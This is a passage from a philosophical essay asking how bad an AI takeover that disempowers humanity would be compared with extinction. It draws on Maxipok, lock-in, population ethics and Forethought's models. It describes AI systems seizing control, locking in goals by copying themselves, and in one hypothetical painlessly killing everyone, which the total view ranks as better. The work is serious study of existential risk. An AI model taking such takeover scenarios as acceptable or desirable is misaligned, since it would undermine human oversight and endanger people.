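But AI successors might survive much longer than humans would have. Suppose human control means a 10% risk of extinction in every century, while AI successors face a risk of 0.01% and create only 1% as much value per century. The expected value of their future is 0.01 × 9,999, or about 100 human centuries. Under human control it is only 9, so by this measure the AI takeover would be an existential eucatastrophe. But if the risk under human control would have fallen to 0.01% after two centuries, the expected value under human control is about 8,100 human centuries,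 and the same takeover destroys about 99% of it.

Anyone who thinks that a long-lasting but mediocre AI regime would be an existential catastrophe also has to think that humans had a reasonable chance of lasting a long time. Humans would have had that chance if some version of the time-of-perils hypothesis is true, or if the risk was low from the start.

### How a loss of control could become permanent

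*High risk, low reward* and *Three mistakes* both treat every existential catastrophe as an extinction. People might recover from disempowerment, but not from extinction. No government has lasted more than a tiny fraction of a million years, and it isn't obvious why a future one would. However, *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two mechanisms that could produce lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

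One way a loss could last is for AI systems to enforce a set of laws or goals indefinitely. Unlike a human ruler, an AI system could store exact copies of itself in many places and compare itself with the original to check whether its goals had changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a system told to uphold a constitution could keep reproducing and enforcing it in this way. Either people or the AI systems themselves might write the constitution. A dictator who was secure for only ten years could use that time to gain another twenty, and by then might have AI able to make the regime permanent.

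This mechanism removes some, but not all, of the usual reasons regimes fall. Copying preserves mistakes as well as goals, so the same flaw could exist in every copy. A constitution also has to apply to situations its writers never imagined, and faithful copies might interpret it badly. The argument is more convincing for a regime that controls the whole world than for one with rivals that could exploit its mistakes.

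The other mechanism is ownership of star systems. A group that holds one may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. The attacker has to cross enormous distances and hit targets light years away, while the defenders can surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If defence is this much easier than attack, whoever settles a star system first could keep it for as long as they survive.

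*Beyond Existential Risk* considers some form of lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. This judgement concerns technologies nobody has built, and we can't test it against history. If star systems really are easy to defend, that could also protect humans. A takeover on Earth wouldn't disempower people who already held another star system, and the share of value lost would depend partly on how many systems they held.

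### If the effects wash out

Some people doubt that anything short of extinction affects the very long run, because dictatorships fall, the effects of wars fade, and values change again. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view persistence scepticism, and points out that it would support keeping civilisation alive, whoever runs it, rather than preventing every existential catastrophe. A civilisation of AI systems that began with human inventions would still count, so preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a priority.

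That conclusion holds only if the takeover itself makes little lasting difference to the value of the future, either because humans regain control or because AI successors end up creating about as much value as humans would have. The history of human dictatorships provides some evidence for the first possibility but almost none about the second.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, starts from how much longer the far future could last than the near future. As *Three mistakes* explains, his model includes "exogenous nullifying events", later events that cancel an action's effects. A negative one is a later extinction that destroys the civilisation somebody saved. A positive one brings about the good outcome even if nobody had acted. In Thorstad's simplified version, an action that raises the chance of humanity surviving the next thousand years by p is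 worth:

**p × ∫ (value of Earth + value of the stars settled by time t) × e^(−rt) dt**

The last term is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by time t, if such events occur at a constant rate of r per year. The integral adds up the remaining value across all future years.

Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on the long-term action with spending it on health programmes that produce 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumes that humanity starts settling the stars in a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light, and that each star is worth 5% as much as the Earth. The long-term action is better if r is below 0.0135% per year, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would take about a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on. With that slower expansion, the long-term action is better only if r is below about 0.15% per century.

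Thorstad assumes that positive nullifying events are impossible. This is reasonable for extinction, since an extinct species doesn't come back, though another might eventually take its place. But a successful revolt against AI systems would be a positive nullifying event, so the assumption isn't reasonable for disempowerment.

We can add recovery to the constant-risk model by giving humanity a 1% chance of regaining control in each century. We also assume that a century without human control is worth nothing. After a takeover, a century is lost only if humanity has neither died out nor regained control by its end.

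| Risk of extinction per century | Centuries lost to extinction | Centuries lost to disempowerment | Share of the baseline lost to disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8 | 91% |
| 1% | 99 | 49 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 90 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 98 | 1% |

Disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction in a dangerous world, because humanity will probably die out before it can recover. Extinction destroys far more value in a safe world, but disempowerment that ends after about a hundred centuries takes up only 1% of that world's future. Disempowerment removes at least half the baseline only if the chance of recovery in each century is no higher than the risk of extinction, and at least 90% only if that chance is no more than about a ninth of the risk. If the extinction risk is 0.01% per century, a ninth of it is about 1 in 90,000.

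That is a demanding standard, although the chance of recovery and the risk of extinction might not be independent. A single AI regime that prevented wars, plagues and dangerous inventions for a million years would probably also be good at preventing revolts. If safety after a takeover depends on such a regime, the control that keeps the risk of extinction extremely low could also keep the chance of recovery extremely low. Recovery seems more likely if civilisation is safe because power is spread over many groups and places.

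Growth makes temporary disempowerment matter even less, provided that humans take back everything when they recover. If the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, most of the value comes late. When recovery and extinction are equally likely, disempowerment removes about half the baseline expected value if value is constant over time, but only about 6% if it grows cubically. However, if AI systems have already settled the stars and can defend them, humans who retake Earth might have only one star out of billions. Humans who regained control before anyone left the Solar System could recover most of the future's value.

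## Whether futures are either very good or nearly worthless

Dividing futures into existential catastrophes and survival is a good shortcut if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, because futures in the same group then have similar value. If many futures fall in between, one future without a catastrophe might be worth only half as much as another, and the shortcut ignores this difference.

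The estimates that AI successors would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control don't show whether futures are either very good or nearly worthless, because the estimates could be averages over nearly worthless futures and futures as good as those under human control.

### A rule that can make things worse

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of making existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible, relies on this shortcut because it treats every other future as an "OK outcome". In *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi restate the rule as the testable claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-run future, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at preventing existential catastrophe. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible benefit might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible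 benefit from preventing catastrophe.

They think Maxipok rests mainly on a claim they call Dichotomy. On this claim, the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either near zero or near some very high value, and nothing we do can move the future outside these two clusters. Maxipok follows if we can also change the chance of ending up in the bad cluster, and if differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk would be a less useful concept if likely futures varied continuously from bad to good.

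To see what Maxipok leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action x with a default action b, which wastes the time or money available. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it:

**Change in expected value = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)**

The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely. The second is the benefit of making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

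Their example is *Strong World Government*. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without this government is worth 1 when nobody destroys it, the sums are:

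- Lower extinction risk: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Worse future: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Overall: −0.04

Someone following Maxipok would support the world government, even though it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. If it removed a 5% risk of extinction rather than a 1% risk, expected value would be the same with or without it, and if it removed a larger risk, it would raise expected value. We need to know both the risk it removes and the damage it does to the future to decide whether to support it.

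### When a catastrophe leaves something of value

The formula gives every existential catastrophe a value of zero. That is right for extinction, but a future under AI successors might be worth something, and we might be able to make it better or worse. The version below allows for this. It is an extension of MacAskill and Assadi's formula and does not appear in their paper. D is the expected value of the future if the catastrophe happens:

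**Change in expected value = (P_x − P_b)(K_b − D_b) + P_x(K_x − K_b) + (1 − P_x)(D_x − D_b)**

The first term now uses the difference between the two futures, because preventing a takeover also prevents whatever good the AI successors would have done. The last term is new, and equals the improvement in the future after a catastrophe multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe.

Suppose a future under human control is worth 39 points, a future under AI successors is worth 10, and a takeover has a 20% chance. Reducing that chance by one percentage point, to 19%, would add 0.01 × (39 − 10) = 0.29 points of expected value. Making the successors' future about 15% better, raising its value from 10 to 11.45, would add the same amount (0.2 × 1.45 = 0.29) while the chance of a takeover stays at 20%.

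If Dichotomy were true, the same improvement would make AI successors about four percentage points more likely to match humans. A takeover by successors who matched humans wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, so people following Maxipok would have a reason to work on this too. They would overlook the improvement only if it made a poor future slightly less poor.

### Whether good societies keep getting better

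Defenders of Dichotomy need to explain why so few futures would be middling. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean, for instance, that any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others fly past.

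Their counterexample is an immortal dictator with complete power. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The value of that society would depend on what the dictator wanted, and could be almost anything.

Economics offers a better argument for convergence. Extra spending on ourselves helps us less and less, but extra spending on a moral cause may keep doing just as much good. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. They would spend the first 100 on themselves and the rest on doing good. The share spent on doing good would be half if they had 200, but 99.99% if they had a million. If people in the far future are enormously rich, even those with a weak wish to do good might spend nearly everything on it.

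MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as others collect stamps. People might also spend their fortunes on moral causes that aren't good, such as building ever more temples to their god. One reader of the paper answered that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a particular cause, would share what they know and come to hold similar moral views. That might make their societies alike, but the views they share could still be wrong.

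Convergence could also undermine the case for fearing disempowerment. If almost any capable society ends up close to the best possible future, AI successors might too, in which case little value would be lost if they replaced humanity. Someone who defends Maxipok by appealing to convergence but still thinks an AI takeover would be a catastrophe has to explain why human societies would get close to the best future and AI successors wouldn't. Soares's claim that kindness depends on the details of human evolution is one possible explanation.

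### Value with an upper limit

Most surviving civilisations might also be nearly as good as possible if value has an upper limit that is easy to approach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a version of the total view with such a limit:

**V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))**

Here v₁(o) is the first person's wellbeing in outcome o, and so on for every possible person, with 0 for anyone who doesn't exist. The function f always increases with total wellbeing but stays below a fixed limit. One example is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is about 0.76 at 1 and 0.96 at 2, and never exceeds 1. If f is tanh, multiplying a total wellbeing of 2 by a million makes the world less than 4% better.

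Many people's intuitions fit a limit of this kind. *Common-sense utopia* is a future in which a hundred billion people at a time are free and wonderfully happy. Science advances safely, wars have ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. MacAskill and Assadi think that, by ordinary intuitions, no future is so good that it would be worth giving up a guarantee of Common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If so, no future is more than 1,000 times as good as Common-sense utopia. On the total view, however, filling billions of galaxies with equally happy people would be billions of times better.

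The limit has to fall in a fairly narrow range to support Dichotomy. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. If the world were already close, a long future would add little.

A limit on total value also makes the importance of our actions depend on people we can't affect. In one example, adding 1 unit of wellbeing raises value by 0.76 if nobody else exists, but by only 0.03 if past people and aliens already have 2 units between them. How good it is to create happy people today would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Theories without this dependence are called separable, and MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd to give up separability.

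In a large enough universe, the limit on value may not change what we should do. Humanity can probably make only a tiny difference to total wellbeing, and over such a small range, a smooth curve of value against wellbeing is almost straight. Suppose others already have 2 units of wellbeing, and humanity can add either 0.001 or 0.002. The larger contribution adds 1.998 times as much value as the smaller one. Since doubling the wellbeing we create almost exactly doubles the value we add, a small happy civilisation is still far short of the best we could do.

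We could instead put a limit on the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, discusses this option in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay with Fin Moorhouse. They find that the result depends on how we combine good and bad things:

- If good and bad things have separate limits, happiness around many stars can be worth little more than happiness around one. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars could then lose more than half of the achievable value because of misery around a single star.
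- If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a million galaxies of misery and enough happiness to balance them are together worth nothing. Adding one Common-sense utopia around a single star would turn this into a future with most of the value possible.

Only the second method makes a near-best future easy to reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think its result is strange. (Whether badness has a limit at all is a separate problem.)

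Accepting a low limit would also weaken the case against disempowerment. Suppose AI systems take over and use the galaxy for worthless things, but leave a hundred billion people as happy as in Common-sense utopia. If that utopia is close to the best possible future, humanity has lost very little except its say in how civilisation develops. A low limit could therefore make Maxipok a good rule, but it might also make comfortable disempowerment count as an OK outcome.

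### How much better the best things could be

Dichotomy might be true without any limit if the best use of resources were vastly better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If only pleasure matters, valorium might be a computer designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. A civilisation that made anything else would create almost no value compared with one that made valorium. Roughly, this requires the other good uses of resources to average less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones.

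To judge whether futures are either very good or nearly worthless, we need to compare the best use of resources with the uses that future people are likely to choose. It isn't enough to point out that most ways of arranging matter are worthless, because people don't arrange matter at random. For example, General Motors produces working cars, even though most ways of arranging matter wouldn't produce one.

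Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived brightness of a light or loudness of a sound rises only with the logarithm of its physical strength, and pleasure may work in a similar way. Both patterns could be real, since holding your newborn child might be far better than eating ice cream even if holding twins isn't twice as good as holding one baby.

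We can test whether we believe in differences this large by comparing two lives that each last ten years. In the first, every moment is as good as the best moments of your life so far. In the second, you have three days of the best experience possible, and the rest is neutral. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so if the first life seems better, you probably don't think the best possible experience is thousands of times better than the best you have known.

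MacAskill and Assadi think most people would either choose the ten good years or be unsure. But we may be unable to imagine the alternative. We didn't evolve to be as happy as possible, so other minds might be capable of much greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, and it is hard to see how anyone could reach a firmer answer by asking humans about experiences that no human has had.

### Dividing up space

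Even if valorium is thousands of times better than anything else, the future could fall between very good and nearly worthless, because different groups might control different parts of space. If those that make valorium control 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value. Increasing their share to 31% adds another percentage point without preventing any existential catastrophe. Individuals may also spend some of what they own on doing good and the rest on themselves. An AI takeover that left humans a quarter of the star systems could also lead to a future in between.

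One reader objected that dividing space among a vast number of groups might support Dichotomy. The groups' differences would average out, so every surviving future would have about the same value and extinction would be the main thing to avoid. This could be right if the groups' values were unrelated. But if thousands of groups got their values from a few countries or companies that settled space first, the average would depend heavily on which countries or companies those were.

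MacAskill and Assadi also argue that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose we give Dichotomy a 50% chance of being true and, if it is false, consider every value between 0 and 100 equally likely. The future then has a 30% chance of having a value between 20 and 80, which is too high to ignore. Their argument could fail if the best futures would be far more valuable with Dichotomy true than with it false, but working that out requires comparing value across moral theories.

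### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In an online reply, another reader said that MacAskill and Assadi had refuted a stronger rule than the one Maxipok's defenders accept. As a rule of thumb, Maxipok can be wrong in some cases and still lead to better decisions than the alternatives. The paper gives examples of good actions that Maxipok would miss, but doesn't show that people who looked for such actions would usually do more good.

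This reader preferred a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most predictable, lasting changes away from the best futures would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. *Strong World Government* would be an exception, which this form allows because it is only a rule of thumb.

That is a fair defence of Maxipok, although the weaker claim needs evidence too. If AI successors would create a future 10–30% as good as ours, then an AI takeover, one of the lasting changes people worry about most, would be an exception to that claim. In that case, Maxipok would still be useful, because preventing the takeover would save most of the value, but we shouldn't ignore chances to improve what happens after one.

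Maxipok may also be easier for people to follow together, because rival governments can agree not to destroy the world without agreeing on what the future should be like. But it isn't always clear how to avoid catastrophe. One reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, pointed out that we don't know whether slowing AI development or pressing ahead would reduce the risk more.

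MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These might include decisions about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems. They suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and major treaties that lapse unless countries renew them. Such measures might help even if we don't yet know which future is best.

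### Surviving and flourishing

How much Maxipok leaves out depends on how good we expect the future to be if we avoid catastrophe. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) presents a simple model for this:

**Expected value of the future ≈ Surviving × Flourishing**

Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. The model assumes that we can't change the risk of catastrophe in later centuries.

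Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. The expected value is then 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Increasing Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

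The table shows how much this ratio depends on the starting figures. The second row is added for comparison, and the others use Forethought's estimates.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
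| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

Preventing a catastrophe may be worth even less than the model implies, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. Forethought imagines two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19%, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and a Flourishing of 1%. If we learn that we have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance we live in the badly run world. The expected value of the future we saved is then only 1.9% of the value of the best feasible future, rather than 10%, the average for the two worlds.

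A large ratio doesn't mean that improving the future should come first, since nobody knows how to make the future perfect. Forethought guesses that improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than preventing catastrophe, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, and concludes that the two have roughly comparable priority. Even comparable priority would be hard to defend without the low figure for Flourishing.

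### Why a good future might be worth a tenth of the best

The argument for a figure like 10% starts with "No Easy Eutopia", in which Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single mistake could ruin most of a future's value. Many past societies accepted slavery without seeing it as a serious wrong. A rich and peaceful civilisation might similarly mistreat its digital minds, or it might fill the galaxy with blissful beings when what matters is friendship and achievement. Its members might be content and never notice the mistake.

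They illustrate this by treating value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A very good future, at the 99.9th percentile, is worth about 0.48, so the average future has about 6.5% of its value.

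This result depends on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get one thing right may get the others right too. If all five factors were always equal, the average future would be worth about 0.17. If they were independent but never fell below 0.5, the average would be about 0.24. The model shows how Flourishing could be as low as 10%, but it isn't evidence that the real figure is that low.

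People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet planes are common because people design them. They therefore also need to argue that future people won't aim successfully at what is best, and they do so in another essay in the series.

Anyone who thinks Common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible will also reject the 10%. "No Easy Eutopia" includes a calculation that supports this view. Suppose three theories are equally likely, one with no limit on value and two with a low upper limit. Common-sense utopia might be worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on the first theory and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is about 0.53, so if we combine the theories this way, a future confined to our solar system would have more than half the value of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill call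 this method arbitrary and think that theories without a limit should count for more.

### What people disagreed about in 2025

In March 2025, a few months before these essays appeared, the EA Forum held its *Existential Choices Debate Week*. The forum is a website for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Participants debated the similar question of whether one more person or donor would do more good by making extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which we survive.

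Several people who chose preventing extinction as the priority accepted that improving the future might matter more, but doubted that anyone could do it. One of them, in the *Discussion Thread*, agreed that going from 0% to 1% of the possible value is as good as going from 98% to 99%, but thought extinction was one of very few events whose effects we could expect to last. Another was uncomfortable with shaping the future at all, because the ideals of a century ago often look bad today. Preventing extinction at least has support from most moral outlooks.

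Some participants, however, doubted that survival would lead to a very good future. One pointed to how humans treat animals, and thought that people who prioritized preventing extinction were too confident about the value of the future they wanted to save. This view is consistent with a low figure for Flourishing, but it could also be a reason to think that survival itself is worth little.

The organisers caused confusion by defining "our" extinction as the extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth. Under that definition, an AI takeover that killed every human might not count. One participant therefore classed most work on AI risk as improving the future rather than preventing extinction, while another ignored the definition because it was so far from the ordinary meaning. Peter Wildeford objected that the two options weren't as separate as people thought, since much work on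 global catastrophes deals with threats short of extinction.

Disempowerment is just as hard to place in the Surviving-Flourishing model. In his introduction to the series, MacAskill lists permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive. But Forethought formally defines a near-total loss as one that leaves the future's value within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100%. Suppose humans in control would achieve a future worth 10%, and AI successors a quarter of that. The AI future would be worth 2.5%, so the takeover would count as survival, even though it removed three-quarters of the value of the human-led future.

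Preventing the takeover has the same benefit whichever group we put it in. Removing a 20% chance of it would add 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5 percentage points to expected value. If that chance remained, raising the value of the human-led future from 10% to just under 12% would add as much. If the human-led future were instead worth 80% of the best and the successors again achieved a quarter of that, removing the same chance of takeover would add 12 points. Improving the human-led future with that chance still in place could add at most 16.

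## Whether lives that never begin count as a loss

The argument that comfortable disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction depends mostly on people who don't exist yet and may never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether and how such people count, so their theories rank the following four futures differently. Every life in these futures is equally good unless it is cut short.

- A: Humans stay in charge and flourish for 1,000 centuries, with 10 billion people living in each.
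- B: Everyone alive today dies painlessly now, and nobody comes after them.
- C: AI systems take control for the same 1,000 centuries. Everyone alive today lives out a good life, and 1 billion people live in each later century.
- D: AI successors painlessly kill everyone alive today, and 100 trillion good artificial lives follow.

### Adding up every life

On the total view, the value of a future is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. If each good life is worth 1, the future lives in D add up to 100 trillion, those in A to 10 trillion and those in C to about 1 trillion, while B has none. The eight billion people alive today hardly affect these sums, so the order from best to worst is D, A, C, B. Replacing A with D multiplies the value of the future by ten, so on this view a takeover that killed every living human would be an existential eucatastrophe.

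The main argument for the total view is that if it is good for a life to go well, more such lives mean more good. The view is also separable, so the welfare of past people makes no difference to what we should do. Greaves notes that the total view naturally implies that extinction is enormously bad, while the implications of person-affecting views are less clear.

The theory's main drawback is that it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of 10 billion people with wonderful lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. If a wonderful life is worth 1 and a barely good one 0.001, then 11 trillion barely good lives have a total value of 11 billion, compared with 10 billion for the wonderful lives. Some defenders reply that nobody can properly imagine 11 trillion lives, so our reaction to the comparison is poor evidence.

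The same arithmetic applies to AI successors. D remains better than A as long as each artificial life is worth more than a tenth of a human one. If the successors could make enough copies of themselves, the total value of their lives would exceed that of the whole human future, even if each life had almost nothing good in it.

### Averages and critical levels

Judging outcomes by average welfare could avoid the repugnant conclusion, since a huge population with drab lives has a low average. But the average has to include people who have already died. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far and their lives were worth 0.5 each, because so many were poor and died young. The average over all of history is then about 0.9995 in D, 0.995 in A, 0.955 in C and 0.5 in B. This is the same order as on the total view, but A, C and D are now close together because a trillion good lives are enough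 to outweigh the hardships of the past.

The average view has a worse problem than the one it solves. If a million people have lives worth 100, adding another million with lives worth 50 lowers the average to 75. Adding a thousand people whose lives are torment, worth −100 each, lowers it only to 99.8. On the average view, creating the thousand tormented people is therefore better than creating the million happy ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

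Critical-level theories still add up welfare but subtract a fixed amount for each life, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that amount. With a critical level of 0.1, a life worth 1 adds 0.9 and a life worth 0.001 subtracts 0.099. No number of barely good lives can then be better than 10 billion wonderful ones. However, creating enough people whose lives are good but below the critical level would be worse than creating a few people in agony, which is the sadistic conclusion again.

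A critical level also makes the ranking of the four futures depend on how good the lives are. If each life is worth 1, the order is D, A, C, B, as on the total view. If each is worth 0.05, every added life makes the world slightly worse, and the order reverses. Extinction would then be best and a vast AI civilisation worst, even though everyone in it would be glad to be alive.

### Better or worse for someone

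In B, the trillions of people who would have lived in A never exist. On person-affecting views, this isn't a loss, because nobody misses out. On a narrow person-affecting view, we compare two outcomes by how each person fares in them, ignoring anyone who exists in only one. A and C tie, because people alive today live out good lives in both. B and D also tie, and are worse, because everyone alive today dies in both.

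Parfit showed that this leads to a problem even when we are sure future people will exist. He imagined a community that can either conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up would make life a little better now and much worse in later centuries. The choice also affects whom people meet and when they have children, so after a few centuries, no one alive would have existed if the community had chosen differently. If their lives are still worth living, using up the resources was not worse for them, and it seems to have been worse for no one. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

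A takeover would change who is born in the same way. Suppose that in C, the people of later centuries have dreary lives worth 0.01 instead of good ones. They are different people from those who would have lived in A, so on the narrow view A and C still tie. On that view, it would be no loss if an AI regime made every later human life dreary for 100,000 years.

Wide person-affecting views are meant to avoid this. In one version, we match later people in one outcome with later people in the other, even though they are different individuals, and compare how good their lives are. Anyone left unmatched doesn't count. If later lives in C are worth 0.6 and those in A are worth 1, C is worse by 0.4 for each of a trillion matched people, or 400 billion in total.

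This gives the right answer about dreary lives but makes it hard to use expected value. B is worse than A by at most 8 billion, since only people alive today lose anything. C is better than B by about the same amount, because the people alive today survive and the extra people don't count. But if A is 400 billion better than C, and C is 8 billion better than B, then A should be 408 billion better than B. No single set of values fits all three comparisons, and we need a single value for each outcome to calculate expected value.

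The philosopher John Broome raised a related objection to the idea that adding people is neutral. Suppose that after a takeover nobody has any more children, as with Schell's sterilising substance. If new people make no difference, that future is exactly as good as one where later lives are worth 0.6, and as one where they are worth 1. Those two futures should then be equally good, but the second is clearly better.

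One could answer that adding people makes an outcome neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good, but this kind of neutrality can cancel out real losses. If the 100 trillion artificial lives make D impossible to compare with B, they may also make D impossible to compare with C. We could then no longer say that killing everyone was worse than leaving them in comfort.

### Happy lives and miserable lives

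Ignoring everyone who exists in only one outcome also implies something else few people accept, that creating a child who will suffer terribly and then die is no worse than creating nobody. Most of us think that the misery a life would contain is a reason not to create it, but that the happiness it would contain is not a reason we must create it. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the best-known statement of the second half in 1973, writing that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

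It is hard to explain why happiness and misery should differ in this way. Johann Frick (2020), in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry*, compares creating people to making promises. We have a reason to keep any promise we make, but no reason to make promises just so we can keep them. Similarly, he argues, we have a reason to ensure that if someone exists, their life goes well. We meet this standard equally well by creating nobody or by creating a happy person, but we violate it by creating a miserable person.

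Any realistic future will contain some miserable lives, so the ranking depends heavily on whether happy lives can make up for them. Suppose 1% of future lives are as bad as the others are good. Then A contains 100 billion miserable lives, C contains 10 billion and D contains a trillion. If future happy lives add no value and can't offset misery, B is the best outcome, because eight billion people lose the rest of their lives but no miserable lives are created. C comes next, ahead of A. If happy lives can offset miserable ones but add nothing beyond that, they cancel all the misery here, and the ranking is the same as on the narrow view.

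In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Teruji Thomas (2022) constructed several complete theories that respect the asymmetry and also apply to choices with uncertain results. He thereby answered the complaint that the asymmetry is only an intuition about simple cases. But accepting the asymmetry doesn't settle how bad extinction or disempowerment would be, because there are several theories to choose from.

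### What Arrhenius proved

Each of these theories has an implication that most people find very hard to accept, and this is not for lack of ingenuity. A short argument, which Michael Huemer used in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), shows the difficulty with three populations:

1. A million people have lives worth 100.
2. The same people have lives worth 101, and another 99 million people have lives worth 1.
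3. All 100 million people have lives worth 3.

Moving from 1 to 2 benefits everyone in the original population and adds only lives worth living. Moving from 2 to 3 makes everyone equal and raises total welfare from 200 million to 300 million. If both moves are improvements, 3 is better than 1. With larger numbers, the same steps lead to lives that are barely worth living. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, we have to deny that one of these moves is an improvement, or deny that two improvements in a row make things better overall.

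Arrhenius proved more general results of this kind. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), he showed that any theory that ranks outcomes by welfare alone and satisfies three modest conditions leads to at least one of three conclusions: the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare. He later proved similar theorems from weaker conditions.

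The theorems show that a counterintuitive implication is not enough reason to reject a theory, because every rival will have one too. Someone who rejects the total view because of the repugnant conclusion therefore still needs to show that their own theory's implications are easier to accept. The theorems don't show that the total view is correct, or which condition to give up.

### How much of the loss remains

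The table compares the loss from comfortable disempowerment (A to C) with the loss from extinction (A to B), using the figures above. The critical level is 0.1.

| Theory | Order, best first | Loss from disempowerment as a share of the loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total | D, A, C, B | 90% |
| Average | D, A, C, B | 8% |
| Critical level, lives worth 1 | D, A, C, B | 90% |
| Narrow person-affecting | A and C tie, then B and D tie | None |
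| Strict asymmetry, 1% of lives miserable | B, C, A, D | None, as C is better than A |

Comfortable disempowerment is worse than human control on both the average and total views, but the size of the loss can differ between them. On the average view, such disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe only if the loss threshold is below 8%.

On person-affecting views, the harm of disempowerment depends on what happens to people alive now and to those who will exist anyway. A takeover in 2050 can't change who is born before then, so a child born in 2045 counts even for someone who gives no weight to merely possible people. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left each, extinction takes away 320 billion years of life. A takeover that kills half of humanity in expectation, as Greenblatt guessed, takes away half of those years. One that kills nobody but makes every remaining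 year 5% worse does a twentieth as much harm as extinction, and one that cures diseases might do more good than harm. Deaths therefore account for most of the possible loss on a person-affecting view, whereas in the earlier worked example a 25% chance that everyone dies added only about one percentage point to the loss.

This is also a problem for the definition of existential catastrophe, which uses extinction as its benchmark. Greaves says the definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. She expects people who doubt this would still want to count some disasters, such as a totalitarian takeover made possible by technology, as existential catastrophes, and would need a different benchmark to do so.

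### Paying to protect people alive now

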